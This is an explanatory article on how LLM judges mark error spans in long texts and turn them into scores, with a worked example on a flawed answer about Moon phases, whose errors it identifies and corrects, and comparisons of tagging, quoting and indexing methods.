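# Error-span annotation by LLM judges: how errors in long texts are marked, weighted and turned into a score

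## From a marked error to a score

In error-span annotation, a grader marks each stretch of text that contains an error and notes the error's type and severity. A formula then assigns penalty points to each mark and converts the total into a score. People have marked translations this way for years. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs) to do the marking, first for translations and later for summaries, reports and answers to questions.

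An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to evaluate a text that a person or another model wrote. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more texts and returns a verdict, with or without an explanation. The instruction contains the original question and the form of the verdict, and it may add grading criteria or a reference answer. The verdict can be a score for one text, a preference between two, or a ranking of several. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, especially when the texts are long.

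The simplest verdict is one number for the whole text. That may be enough for a short answer. If the question was the capital of Australia, a zero leaves little doubt about what went wrong. A long answer makes dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong, and it can also wander, repeat itself or skip half the question. A 7 out of 10 could reflect any mixture of these faults. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) point out that a low score does not show the user of a translation which parts to correct. A wrong score is worse, because nobody can find out where the judge made a mistake.

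Chen and colleagues report a case in which the judge's score was far off. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a quantum chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain, and the whole difficulty lay in that orientation. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments into which text is split for models). Most of it covered the program's general syntax and other background, and only a few sentences addressed the actual problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. The human score is surely more accurate, but a reader could not work out from either number what the answer lacked.

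In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by planting errors in research reports written by AI agents. A model rewrote one passage of each report so that it contained a known failure, and 14 judges scored the clean and damaged versions separately. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the clean report higher in only 47.5% of the 200 pairs. Ties count as misses, and the judge may often have given both versions the same grade, because one bad passage in a long report need not change the overall grade.

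When the judges scored single passages along several set dimensions, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Without the set dimensions, GPT-5.4 gained less than three points. Grading the whole report still worked better for noticing that it had drifted off topic. Because the judges scored passages and did not mark errors, the experiment supports judging a text in parts, but only indirectly supports error-span annotation.

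### Origins in translation

Translation evaluators faced the problem with single grades well before LLM judges existed. They responded with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework developed in the EU-funded QTLaunchPad project and released in 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts: a catalogue of error types with severity levels, and a scoring model that converts the error counts into a number. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has used MQM in its human evaluations since 2021.

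The case for scoring translations by marked errors at WMT came largely from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They argue that any score for a translation already depends on someone noticing errors, so the evaluator may as well write them down. They had professional translators mark the errors in ten English-to-German versions of the same texts, three by humans and seven by machines. WMT's own graders, who gave each sentence a number from 0 to 100, had ranked one of the human translations last. Scores based on the marked errors ranked all three human translations first. Much of the difference came from who was grading, because other professional translators, who gave only a grade from 0 to 6, also ranked the three human translations first.

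In 2023, researchers began using LLMs in place of human annotators. Fernandes and colleagues asked Google's PaLM-2 models to list the errors in a translation, each with its span, severity and category, and then computed a score from the list. Without a few annotated examples in the prompt, the models' lists were uninformative or hard to parse. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 a prompt modelled on the guidelines for human annotators, with three fixed examples used for any language pair. Earlier that year, they had asked GPT models for a score alone.

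Most of the evidence on the method's reliability still comes from translation, and it may not carry over to tasks such as question answering, where there is usually no source text to check the output against.

### An answer about the Moon

Suppose someone asks an AI model why the Moon has phases, how long the cycle lasts and why there is no eclipse every month. The model replies in 200 words:

The Moon orbits the Earth and shines only by reflected sunlight. It has phases because Earth's shadow covers a changing part of its face. At new moon the side that faces us is dark and almost invisible. A few days later a thin crescent appears in the western sky after sunset. About a week after new moon, at first quarter, half of the disc is bright. The bright part keeps growing until full moon, when the whole face shines and the Moon rises around sunset. It then shrinks to a half disc at last quarter,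 to a thin crescent before sunrise, and to nothing. Astronomers call the Moon waxing while the bright part grows, waning while it shrinks, and gibbous when more than half, but not all, of the disc is bright. The full cycle, from one new moon to the next, takes 28.5 days.

It reads well, and a hurried grader might give it a 7, but Earth's shadow does not cause the phases. The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of that half as the Moon orbits the Earth. The cycle lasts 29.5 days. The eclipse question goes unanswered. The Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees to Earth's, so in most months the Moon passes above or below the line on which an eclipse can happen. The answer also includes an irrelevant sentence on the Apollo landings and states twice that the Moon orbits the Earth.

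### The annotation and the penalty total

An annotation is the record of one such error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tuple ⟨*s*, *e*, *c*, *r*⟩, where *s* and *e* are the start and end positions of the error span, *c* is a category from a predefined list, and *r* is an optional reason. The tuple has no separate field for severity; in the paper's translation task, the categories are "major" and "minor". A scheme that records both the kind of error and its severity needs four fields: span, category, severity and an optional reason.

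The judge usually writes its records in JSON, a text format with named fields. A translation prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) requires the exact erroneous text, a category and one of three severities (minor, major or critical), or an empty list if there is no error. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in answers to questions, requires the span, an explanation and an error type but no severity, so a score computed from those records alone could not penalize a serious error more than a minor one. The explanation seems to matter more to the reader than to the judge. In a preliminary test on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, Kasner and colleagues found that two models matched human marks about equally well with and without explanations.

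For the Moon answer, a careful judge would return these five records:

| Span | Category | Severity | Explanation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because Earth's shadow covers a changing part of its face" | factual | major | The shadow reaches the Moon only in a lunar eclipse | 5 |
| "28.5 days" | factual | minor | The cycle lasts 29.5 days | 1 |
| (no text to mark) | omission | major | No answer to the eclipse question | 5 |
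| "Between 1969 and 1972 twelve astronauts walked on the Moon during the Apollo programme." | irrelevant | minor | Outside the question | 1 |
| "The Moon orbits the Earth" (second occurrence) | redundant | minor | Repeats the opening sentence | 1 |

The last column is not the judge's work. It holds the penalty weights, the points that an error of each severity costs, here 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, as in Freitag and colleagues' scheme for translation. Their sum is the penalty total:

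$$P = 2 \times 5 + 3 \times 1 = 13$$

MQM's general formula also lets the category affect the price. *XToM* (2025), which used MQM to check the translations in a multilingual test of language models, gives it as

$$P = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \, m_j \, t_i$$

where *n* is the number of errors of category *i* and severity *j*, *m* the multiplier for the severity and *t* the weight of the category. In the Moon example every category has the weight 1.

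A penalty total of 13 is heavy for a 200-word text but light for a forty-page report. A further step therefore converts the total into a normalised score, a number on a fixed scale such as 0 to 1, usually adjusted for length. In W3C's *MQM Terminology*, only the annotation is manual. Software compiles the errors into a list, calculates the score and, if someone needs a verdict such as pass or fail, assigns a rating.

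This division of labour lets others correct the score. A reader who finds the Apollo sentence harmless can delete that record, which lowers the total to 12. A school that cares about facts but not repetition can change the weights and recompute the score without anyone rereading the answer. For this reason, Freitag and colleagues recommended keeping the list of errors as the basic data and deriving different scores from it for different purposes.

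Some judges list errors and then choose the score themselves, which gives up most of that benefit. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) told its judges to start from 100 and subtract more for major errors than for minor ones, but the prompt named no amounts, so nobody can recompute the score from the list. The study added a second analysis with fixed weights (0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one). In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a protocol for human evaluators, the annotator also gives the overall score directly.

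A computed score has its own weakness because it inherits every mistake in the marking. If the judge overlooks the missing eclipse explanation, the total drops from 13 to 8, and the formula cannot detect the mistake. Such lapses are common enough to worry about, since even two human annotators marked few of the same errors in the summaries of *Real-World Summarization* (2025).

### Claim lists and rubrics

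Two other methods also break a long text into parts before scoring it and are easy to confuse with error-span annotation. One checks a list of claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each fact against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. If the Moon answer yields 25 claims, two of them false, it scores 23/25, or 0.92.

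That score is too high for an answer that gets the main point wrong and ignores a third of the question. The method gives every claim the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, retains. The claim about the cause of the phases therefore counts no more than the one about the direction in which the crescent appears. The missing eclipse explanation doesn't lower the score either, because an omission leaves no claim to check; Min and colleagues state that they measure precision and not recall. The Apollo sentence is true, so it raises the share of true claims unless the graders have a separate label for irrelevant facts, as the human annotators in the original study did.

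Claim lists have one clear advantage, which is that nobody can disagree about where an error begins and ends once the list exists. Two annotators of biographies gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote the biographies. But the user still gets a single number at the end. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) had to add steps to FActScore before it could locate errors in summaries.

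The other method checks the response against a rubric, which *Rubricon* (2026) describes as a checklist of simple statements, each true or false of a given response. The usual formula, given in *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), divides the total points of the criteria that the response meets by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric. Criteria with negative points can penalise faults. A rubric for the Moon question might award 5 points for the true cause of the phases, 5 for the reason eclipses are rare, 3 for listing the main phases in order and 2 for the length of the cycle. The answer earns only the 3 points for listing the phases, so it scores 3/15, or 0.2.

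The same 200 words therefore get 0.92 from a claim list and 0.2 from a rubric, because the claim list is drawn from what the answer contains and the rubric from what it should contain. The rubric is plainly better for omissions, since it includes the eclipse question before anyone reads the answer, but it can miss faults that nobody foresaw. *Rubricon* tells the rubric's author to anticipate flaws and write criteria against them. Hardly anyone would think of astronauts, though, and a general criterion against irrelevant material would not show where the material is. A judge that marks errors can report whatever errors it finds and show where they are.

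Like an ordinary rubric score, a penalty total is a weighted sum, which treats its items as independent. Dhole and colleagues object to this assumption in rubrics and replace the weighted sum with small programs that can handle conditions and exceptions. Lommel and colleagues acknowledge that some errors occur only because another error triggered them. The Moon answer may be an example. An answer that attributes the phases to Earth's shadow can no longer use the shadow to explain what is special about an eclipse, so 10 of the 13 points may come from one misunderstanding.

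## How a judge marks where an error is

A human annotator marks an error by dragging the mouse across it, but a language model can only produce text, so it has to describe the error's location in words or numbers. A program must then find that location in the original text, and many marks end up in the wrong place at this step.

### Tagging, quoting and indexing

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the methods in use into tagging, matching and indexing. "Quoting" is a plainer name for matching, since the model quotes the erroneous words. We can try all three methods on the last sentence of the Moon answer: "The full cycle, from one new moon to the next, takes 28.5 days."

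A judge that tags copies out the whole answer and puts markers around the error, as in `takes <minor>28.5 days</minor>.` The program then removes the markers and records where they were. Apart from the markers, the copy must match the original exactly, but models don't copy reliably. Semin and colleagues point out that they tend to correct typos, capital letters and even false statements as they copy. A judge may well write the correct figure, "29.5 days", between the markers. The copy then no longer matches the answer, and a strict program rejects all of it, including a correct mark on the sentence about Earth's shadow.

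A judge that quotes returns only the words "28.5 days", with a category and a severity, and the program searches the answer for those words. Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-4 judge worked this way, and a translation prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* forbids the model to give positions. The judge has less to copy, but the same words can occur more than once. "The Moon orbits the Earth" occurs twice in the Moon answer, and only the second occurrence is redundant, but a program that takes the first match marks the opening sentence instead. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that 86% of the passages Claude 3.5 Haiku quoted from long English-to-German translations were unique, so about one in seven could not be matched to a single place.

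The judge can state which occurrence it means, but then it has to count them. It can also quote a few neighbouring words. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ask for a quotation of roughly three to six words and the exact error within it. In this example, those would be "takes 28.5 days" and "28.5 days".

A judge that indexes marks an error by giving its start and end positions. Counting from the beginning of the sentence, "28.5 days" runs from character 54 to character 62. If the judge answers 48 to 56, it has marked "takes 28." instead. Models process text as tokens, most of them several characters long, and have no direct access to character counts. Semin and colleagues call the positions "informed guesses". Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that at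 least 80% of the positions did not match the words the model had quoted with them.

The three methods also differ in how much the judge has to write. With tagging, the judge reproduces the whole text however few errors there are, so it would write out all 200 words of the Moon answer to mark "28.5 days". A list of quotations grows with the number and length of the errors, while a list of positions grows only with their number.

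### Which method works best

Semin and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, using four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In three of the tasks, the models looked for names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages, grammatical errors in learners' essays, and errors in translations from English. In the fourth, an artificial task, they had to find a pattern in random strings of about 100 words. The same words could count as a match in one place but not in another, depending on the surrounding text.

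The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the text the model marked is also marked in the reference) and recall (how much of the text marked in the reference the model also marked). Indexing did badly everywhere. Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.7 out of 100 on names when it gave positions, against 82.8 with tags and 81.7 with quotations. When the researchers inserted the position before every word of the input, the score for indexing rose to 70.0. On the artificial task, quoting scored only 48.5, but the score rose to 86.5 when the model was also asked for the number of the occurrence.

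The highest score on translation errors, the task closest to judging, was 14.2, which Gemma 4 31B reached with tags. Tagging and quoting had similar scores on this task, so the low scores were mostly not due to how the models reported an error's location.

In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tested the three formats on OpenAI models with an otherwise identical prompt. The texts were translations from English into six languages, with human marks as the reference. The F1 scores, again out of 100, were:

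| Format | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 20.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 |
| Quoting | 21.2 | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| Indexing | 13.5 | 22.6 | 18.1 |

Tagging was clearly the best method with o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, but not with GPT-4.1, which does not. Yeom and colleagues suggest that reasoning models benefit from placing the tags before deciding on severity and category. That would not explain why indexing beat quoting with the same two models. A separate experiment by Semin and colleagues may explain it, because a reasoning model sometimes numbered the characters one by one before answering.

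Training does not seem to fix the weakness in counting, at least in smaller models. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to find names and report them in five output formats. Average F1 on two standard datasets was about 92 when the models put tags inside the text, 91 when they listed quotations with occurrence numbers, and 54 when they gave character positions.

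### Forcing the model to copy exactly

A model generates text one token at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. A program with access to that list can remove every token that would lead to a faulty copy, and Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch does this for quotations. The model writes freely until it begins a quotation. The first quoted token must come from the judged text, and after that the model can only continue with the words that follow in the text or close the quotation. A judge restricted in this way could not quote "29.5 days" from the Moon answer, because the answer does not contain those words.

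LogitMatch helped most where models tend to correct text as they copy it. One English sentence in the dataset, for example, gave a French town's name as "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. When Llama quoted freely, it left out the spaces, so the program could not find the name. LogitMatch prevented this. It also raised the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on the learners' essays from 15.5 to 23.0, but Llama's score on names fell from 81.7 to 79.8. LogitMatch also cannot distinguish between two identical passages unless the model adds an occurrence number.

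Semin and colleagues also tried to constrain tagging, but gave up because a single token can contain both text and part of a tag. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, solved this by checking the model's copy of the text byte by byte. At each step the model can either continue the original exactly or write a valid tag. The amount of text already copied when a tag opens gives the error's position, even if the passage appears more than once. Tags can also open inside a word. This matters for translations, where 22% of the error spans in their data begin or end inside a word, often at a wrong word ending.

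They tested six open models on six datasets covering names, toxic comments, answers to legal questions, translation errors and learners' essays. Only 56 of 255,312 constrained outputs failed, all from reasoning models that ran out of space or never finished reasoning. Without the constraint, 34.6% of the outputs altered the text and lost all their marks. When the models instead quoted each passage with some context, the program could not find 8.5% of the quotations, and 22.4% of those from the legal passages.

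The gain in accuracy was smaller than these figures suggest. Constrained tagging was about as accurate as quoting with context on the legal passages and the translation errors, and less accurate on the other four datasets. A model copying a text has to choose at every word whether to open a tag, and it opens too many. Its marks on the legal passages averaged 138 characters, against 63 in the reference. But constrained tagging missed the fewest reference spans of the methods compared, so it could be useful for a first draft that a person then corrects.

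A comparison with the earlier results for Gemma 4 31B also puts the constraint in perspective:

| Method | Names | Learners' essays | Translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging (Semin and colleagues) | 88.9 | 52.9 | 14.2 |
| LogitMatch (Semin and colleagues) | 89.2 | 41.7 | 13.1 |
| Tagging without constraint (Štulc and Drchal) | 84.7 | 36.3 | 13.9 |
| Constrained tagging (Štulc and Drchal) | 88.8 | 50.7 | 14.0 |

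Štulc and Drchal gave no credit for altered copies, while Semin and colleagues scored them more leniently. Lenient scoring may therefore provide much of the same benefit as the constraint. These choices made little difference on translation errors. Both constrained methods need token probabilities, so they do not work through a chat interface that returns only text.

Even a judge that copies perfectly has to decide where an error begins and ends. One annotator might mark "28.5", another "28.5 days" and a third "takes 28.5 days". *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for marking errors in Arabic dialect translations. Alamr and colleagues had noticed that an LLM tends to mark only the word it judges wrong, so they had GPT-5.5 tag the errors and a small model, trained on human marks, widen the tags. Widening and some later repairs raised the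 score from 0.469 to 0.498, enough to win the competition. Yeom and colleagues, however, found that o3 marked more than the error. Probably neither tendency is general, so a developer has to check the specific model and annotation guidelines being used.

### What the prompt changes

Leaving out the explanations was one of several changes that Kasner and colleagues made to the prompt in their preliminary test, which covered 84 weather forecasts and similar texts that models had written from data. The basic version contained the detailed guidelines written for human annotators and asked for an explanation of each mark. They ran it on Llama 3.3 and on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, of the same size. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 1 here:

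| Prompt | Llama F1 | Llama marks per text | DeepSeek F1 | DeepSeek marks per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Without detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| With five examples | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Without explanations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

Without the guidelines, both models marked more and agreed less with the human marks, presumably because they had no instructions on what counts as an error. For the Moon answer, guidelines might state whether a true but unrequested sentence is an error and whether rounding 29.5 days to 30 is acceptable.

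Asking for step-by-step reasoning more than halved Llama's score. The model left real errors unmarked whenever its reasoning produced an argument for accepting them, which Kasner and colleagues call overthinking. DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default, so the request changed little. With 84 short texts, differences of one or two hundredths are not meaningful, but the effects of guidelines on both models and of reasoning on Llama are too large to dismiss.

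Including examples in the prompt helped Llama but hurt DeepSeek-R1, and Kasner and colleagues advise against it. In 2023, Fernandes and colleagues needed examples to get usable lists of errors. Developers can now enforce the output format by other means, so examples are less necessary. Almaghout and colleagues found no benefit from them in translation, and Domhan and Zhu found no consistent benefit.

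The evidence on whether explanations help is less settled. They made no real difference in the table above, but in Domhan and Zhu's translation tests, judges based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked translation systems more accurately when they explained each error before naming its category and severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well either way.

A prompt can also shift the balance between marking too much and too little. Yeom and colleagues told o3 to mark an error only when confident, and then only the smallest stretch of text that contained it. Precision rose from 22.0 to 27.3 and recall fell from 38.2 to 32.3. This shift matters a good deal for a penalty total, because every extra mark adds to it.

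The prompt should not state how many errors to expect. In the proofreading tests of *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 for the number of errors it reported and 0.99 once the prompt contained the correct number. The overlap of its marks with the actual errors stayed at 0.20. It reached the correct number by marking the wrong places, which a formula that adds up penalties would not show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found more of the actual errors when given the number, but nobody knows the number for a new text.

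### Longer texts, fewer marks

If a judge finds four errors in each of five pages, it should find twenty when it reads the pages together. Domhan and Zhu tested whether LLM judges do this, using translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. They gave GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models the same material in three sizes: segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens, source and translation combined), whole documents (507 tokens) and groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

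The longer the input, the fewer errors the models marked in the same text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens per document when it judged the whole document at once, and about 1,000 in total when it judged the segments separately. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became worse at ranking translation systems as the input grew. Domhan and Zhu suspect that models have learned to keep their answers short. In a large collection of ordinary chats, 99% of the responses had fewer than 516 tokens, too few for a full list of the errors in a long document.

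These models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle longer texts better, but there are signs of the same problem outside translation. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, F1 was 58% and 60% on two kinds of short research report, but 15% on listing prospectuses and 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. Prospectuses differ from research reports in more than length, so length may not explain the whole drop.

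*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) offers a cleaner but small comparison. It tested models on 36 errors in scientific papers, giving them either the full paper or only the page with the error. With the single page, recall rose by 8.5 points for OpenAI's o3 and by about 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did not improve, so a shorter text does not help a model that cannot recognise the error. The single page also gave the models an unfair advantage, because someone had already picked out the page with the error.

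### One sentence at a time

Cutting a document into pieces would restore the number of marks, but the judge would lose the context. Domhan and Zhu therefore show the model the complete source and translation in each request, ask it to judge only one sentence, and combine the lists of marks from all the sentences. With this method, which they call Focus Sentence Prompting, the number of marks stayed much steadier as the input grew, especially for GPT-4o. On long inputs, the marks also overlapped more with those of human annotators. The judge has to process the whole document again for each sentence, although providers can store the repeated part to reduce the cost.

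Another remedy, giving the judge five examples as long as the text under review, barely helped. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated translations of different lengths worked well. The tuned model ranked systems accurately even though it marked fewer errors in short texts than the other judges did, so marking a consistent number of errors seems to matter more than marking many.

*JuICE* applies a similar method to answers. The judge is given the question and the full response but is told to look for cultural and linguistic errors in only one line. A judge that checked the Moon answer this way would have the same chance as before of catching "28.5 days", Earth's shadow and the Apollo sentence, since each error lies within one sentence.

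Errors that involve two distant sentences are harder to mark. Suppose a text says "The Moon orbits the Earth" twice, and the judge checks each sentence in a separate request. It can see both sentences each time, so it may notice the repetition, but it doesn't know what it marked in the other request and may mark both. The same can happen when two sentences contradict each other. The combined list then needs a check for duplicates so that one error isn't counted twice.

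The missing eclipse explanation is even harder to catch, because no sentence contains it and no request covers it. The judge can assess every sentence correctly and still leave the 5 points for the omission out of the total. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge that their method cannot penalise the omission of a whole sentence, and they prefer fine-tuning where it is available. They did not test how well their method finds errors that depend on distant sentences. Their results show that it keeps a judge checking closely throughout a long text, but not that the judge uses the rest of the document when assessing a sentence.

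### A separate pass for the whole document

FACET, Kim and colleagues' entry for WMT 2026, uses a separate pass for each kind of error and gives the model only the text that pass requires. In one pass, the model checks a segment of the translation for language errors without seeing the source. In another, it checks the segment against its source for errors of meaning. In a third, it reads the whole translation, again without the source, and checks only whether names, technical terms and fixed expressions stay the same throughout. GPT-4.1 mini makes all three passes, and a program merges the results.

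In the consistency pass, the model first lists every recurring person, place or term with all its forms. If one of them has two forms that a reader could take for different things, the model picks the form that does not fit and marks every occurrence of it. It also checks that pronouns agree with the nouns they refer to. In languages with many word endings, the model often marked ordinary inflection as inconsistency, so the program discards the mildest errors from this pass.

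One Czech news report was about a *pilníkárna*, a workshop that made files (the hand tool). Its German translation used *Bürstenfabrik* (brush factory) in the headline and *Schleiferei* (grinding shop) in the body. The consistency pass flagged the change of name, which can't be detected from either segment alone. The meaning pass included the source text but flagged neither word, though both are wrong.

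The consistency pass changed the scores of 10.1% of the 26,885 items but did not change the ranking of the translation systems, partly because consistency errors are rare. Kim and colleagues also found that the model could not reliably track recurring names in a long document, and that some of its marks could not be located. It is not yet clear whether the changed scores were better, because the organisers had not released the human annotations when Kim and colleagues wrote the paper.

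Dividing the work this way still makes sense for long answers. For the Moon answer, a judge could check each sentence for false statements in one pass, and in another read the question with the complete answer and look only for repetition and missing parts. The second pass would cover the full length of the text, where judges are weakest, but the task would be much narrower.

### Choosing among several annotations

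A judge that annotates the same text twice may mark different errors. Developers usually keep the annotation that the model gives the highest probability. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that this annotation can be inaccurate. For one German sentence, Llama 3.3 assigned a much higher probability to its own wrong annotation than to the correct human one.

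They propose to draw many annotations and keep the one most similar, on average, to the rest. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method with a long history in speech recognition and translation. If *S* is the set of sampled annotations and *u* a measure of similarity, each annotation *E* receives the score

$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{E' \in S} u(E, E')$$

The simplest of their similarity measures compares only the penalty totals *P* and *P′* of two annotations, neither of which may exceed 25:

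$$u(E, E') = 1 - \frac{|P - P'|}{25}$$

Suppose a judge annotates the Moon answer three times. Annotation A marks Earth's shadow and "28.5 days", for 6 points. Annotation B marks only "28.5 days", for 1 point. Annotation C marks both of these and the Apollo sentence, and wrongly marks the definition of "gibbous" as a major error, for 12 points. A has a similarity of 0.80 to B and 0.76 to C, an average of 0.78. The averages for B and C are 0.68 and 0.66, so the program keeps A. (Each annotation's similarity to itself is 1 and does not affect the order.)

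This has removed C's false alarm, but also its correct mark on the Apollo sentence. Comparing totals also treats two annotations with the same total as identical, even if they mark entirely different errors. On translations from WMT 2024, the annotations that Llama 3.3 selected by this measure contained 59,600 minor errors, while human annotators had marked 15,500. The measure that worked best in the tests compares annotations character by character and gives credit for near misses. The annotations selected with it contained 13,100 major and 20,100 minor errors, and the most probable annotations contained 18,900 and 18,700. The selected annotations were closer overall to the human ones, which had 9,000 major and 15,500 minor errors.

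Selecting from 256 samples with the character-based measure raised Llama's agreement with human marks from 0.919 to 0.932. The gain is small, and Lyu and colleagues admit that using the same measure to select and assess the annotations works in its favour. Ordinary F1 fell from 0.531 to 0.513, but the judge became better at ranking translation systems, rising from 0.823 to 0.848 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sixteen samples brought little consistent benefit over the usual method, and 1,024 brought hardly more than 256. To avoid generating so many samples, they trained the model to prefer the annotations that the method selects. The trained model did as well with a single annotation.

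Lyu and colleagues also measured how good the samples were by using the human annotation to pick the best of the 256, which is impossible in practice. F1 rose to 0.843, compared with 0.532 when the program chose by similarity to the other samples, measured by F1. The samples therefore often included much better annotations than the ones the program chose. The 0.843 may be somewhat inflated, since it rewards a match with one particular annotator.

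This method cannot distinguish a correct mark that appears in only a few samples from a false alarm. Suppose each annotation of the Moon answer independently has a one-in-ten chance of marking the missing eclipse explanation. Among 16 samples, the chance that at least one marks it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But on average fewer than two do, and the method favours an annotation that resembles the majority, which leave it out. Keeping every mark from every sample would preserve any mark for the omission, but also every false alarm. If the judge never checks whether the answer covers the whole question, all 16 annotations agree in leaving the omission out.

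## Kinds of error: false, irrelevant, redundant and missing content

A judge that has found a faulty passage also has to decide what kind of fault it is. The writer needs to know, because a false sentence needs correcting and an irrelevant one needs deleting. The score may depend on it too, if the formula gives the categories different weights. Four categories cover most faults in the content of a long answer:

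| Category | Definition | What the judge compares the text with |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A statement that is wrong | The facts, or the sources that the text must follow |
| Irrelevant | A passage that neither answers the question nor helps the reader understand the answer | The question and its intended reader |
| Redundant | A passage that repeats earlier content without giving the reader anything new | The rest of the text |
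| Omission | Something that a complete answer needs and the text lacks | An ideal answer |

These definitions condense the guidelines of three annotation projects. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had crowd workers mark errors in short answers based on Wikipedia passages. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors in answers to questions from Reddit. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) had crowd workers mark faults in paragraphs that continued a news story, most of them written by early language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The three sets of guidelines would agree on most clear cases, but not on some common borderline ones.

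### Four hard cases

A true statement can still mislead. Suppose the Moon answer's only sentence about eclipses was "An eclipse can happen only at new moon or full moon." This is correct, but new and full moons both occur every month, so it doesn't explain why eclipses are rare. A judge could call this a factual error, because readers who take the sentence as the explanation are left with a wrong idea, or an omission, because the tilt of the Moon's orbit is missing.

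Sachdeva and colleagues lean towards the factual label. Their guidelines include, as an example of a factual error, an answer stating that carnivores eat only meat. The sample explanation calls this "a reductionist view of animal nutrition", since lions also eat the plants in a zebra's stomach. One way to distinguish factual errors from omissions is to ask how the passage could be repaired. The carnivore error is factual because the words "only meat" must be removed, whereas the eclipse error is an omission because the sentence can stay if another one explains the tilt.

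A correct number can also appear in a false statement. When asked how much it cost to raise the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, one of the models that Wu and colleagues trained gave a figure of about $2 billion. In the source, that is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensating the victims and scrapping the ship. A judge that only checked whether the number appeared in the source would miss the error.

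Some claims are hard to check. Suppose the Moon answer added that most adults cannot explain the phases. The claim is plausible, but the judge has no source for it. Wu and colleagues would count it as an error, an "unverifiable fact", if none of the supplied passages mentioned it. They exempt common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels. Dou and colleagues labelled such claims "Needs Google", told annotators not to look them up, and did not treat them as errors. Human-written paragraphs received more of these labels than any model's, probably because real news contains many names, dates and figures that readers cannot confirm from memory. Sachdeva and colleagues required experts to give a reference or an example showing that a marked claim was wrong, so the experts would have had no grounds to mark the Moon claim.

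The stricter rule makes sense when an answer is supposed to rest on supplied sources. Under that rule, even the correct "29.5 days" is an error if the sources don't give the length of the cycle. When an answer has no supplied sources, deducting points for every unconfirmed claim would mostly penalize specific detail. It seems better to flag the claim for checking and deduct nothing until someone has checked it.

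The relevance of background information is hard to judge because readers need different things. The Moon answer explains the words waxing, waning and gibbous, although the question didn't ask about them. A schoolchild may need the explanation, but an amateur astronomer does not. The guidelines of Sachdeva and colleagues contain a similar case, a question about migraines that briefly take away part of a person's vision. The answer mentions that these migraines are not necessarily painful. The guidelines class this remark as irrelevant because the question was not about pain, but someone who has just had their first attack might find it relevant.

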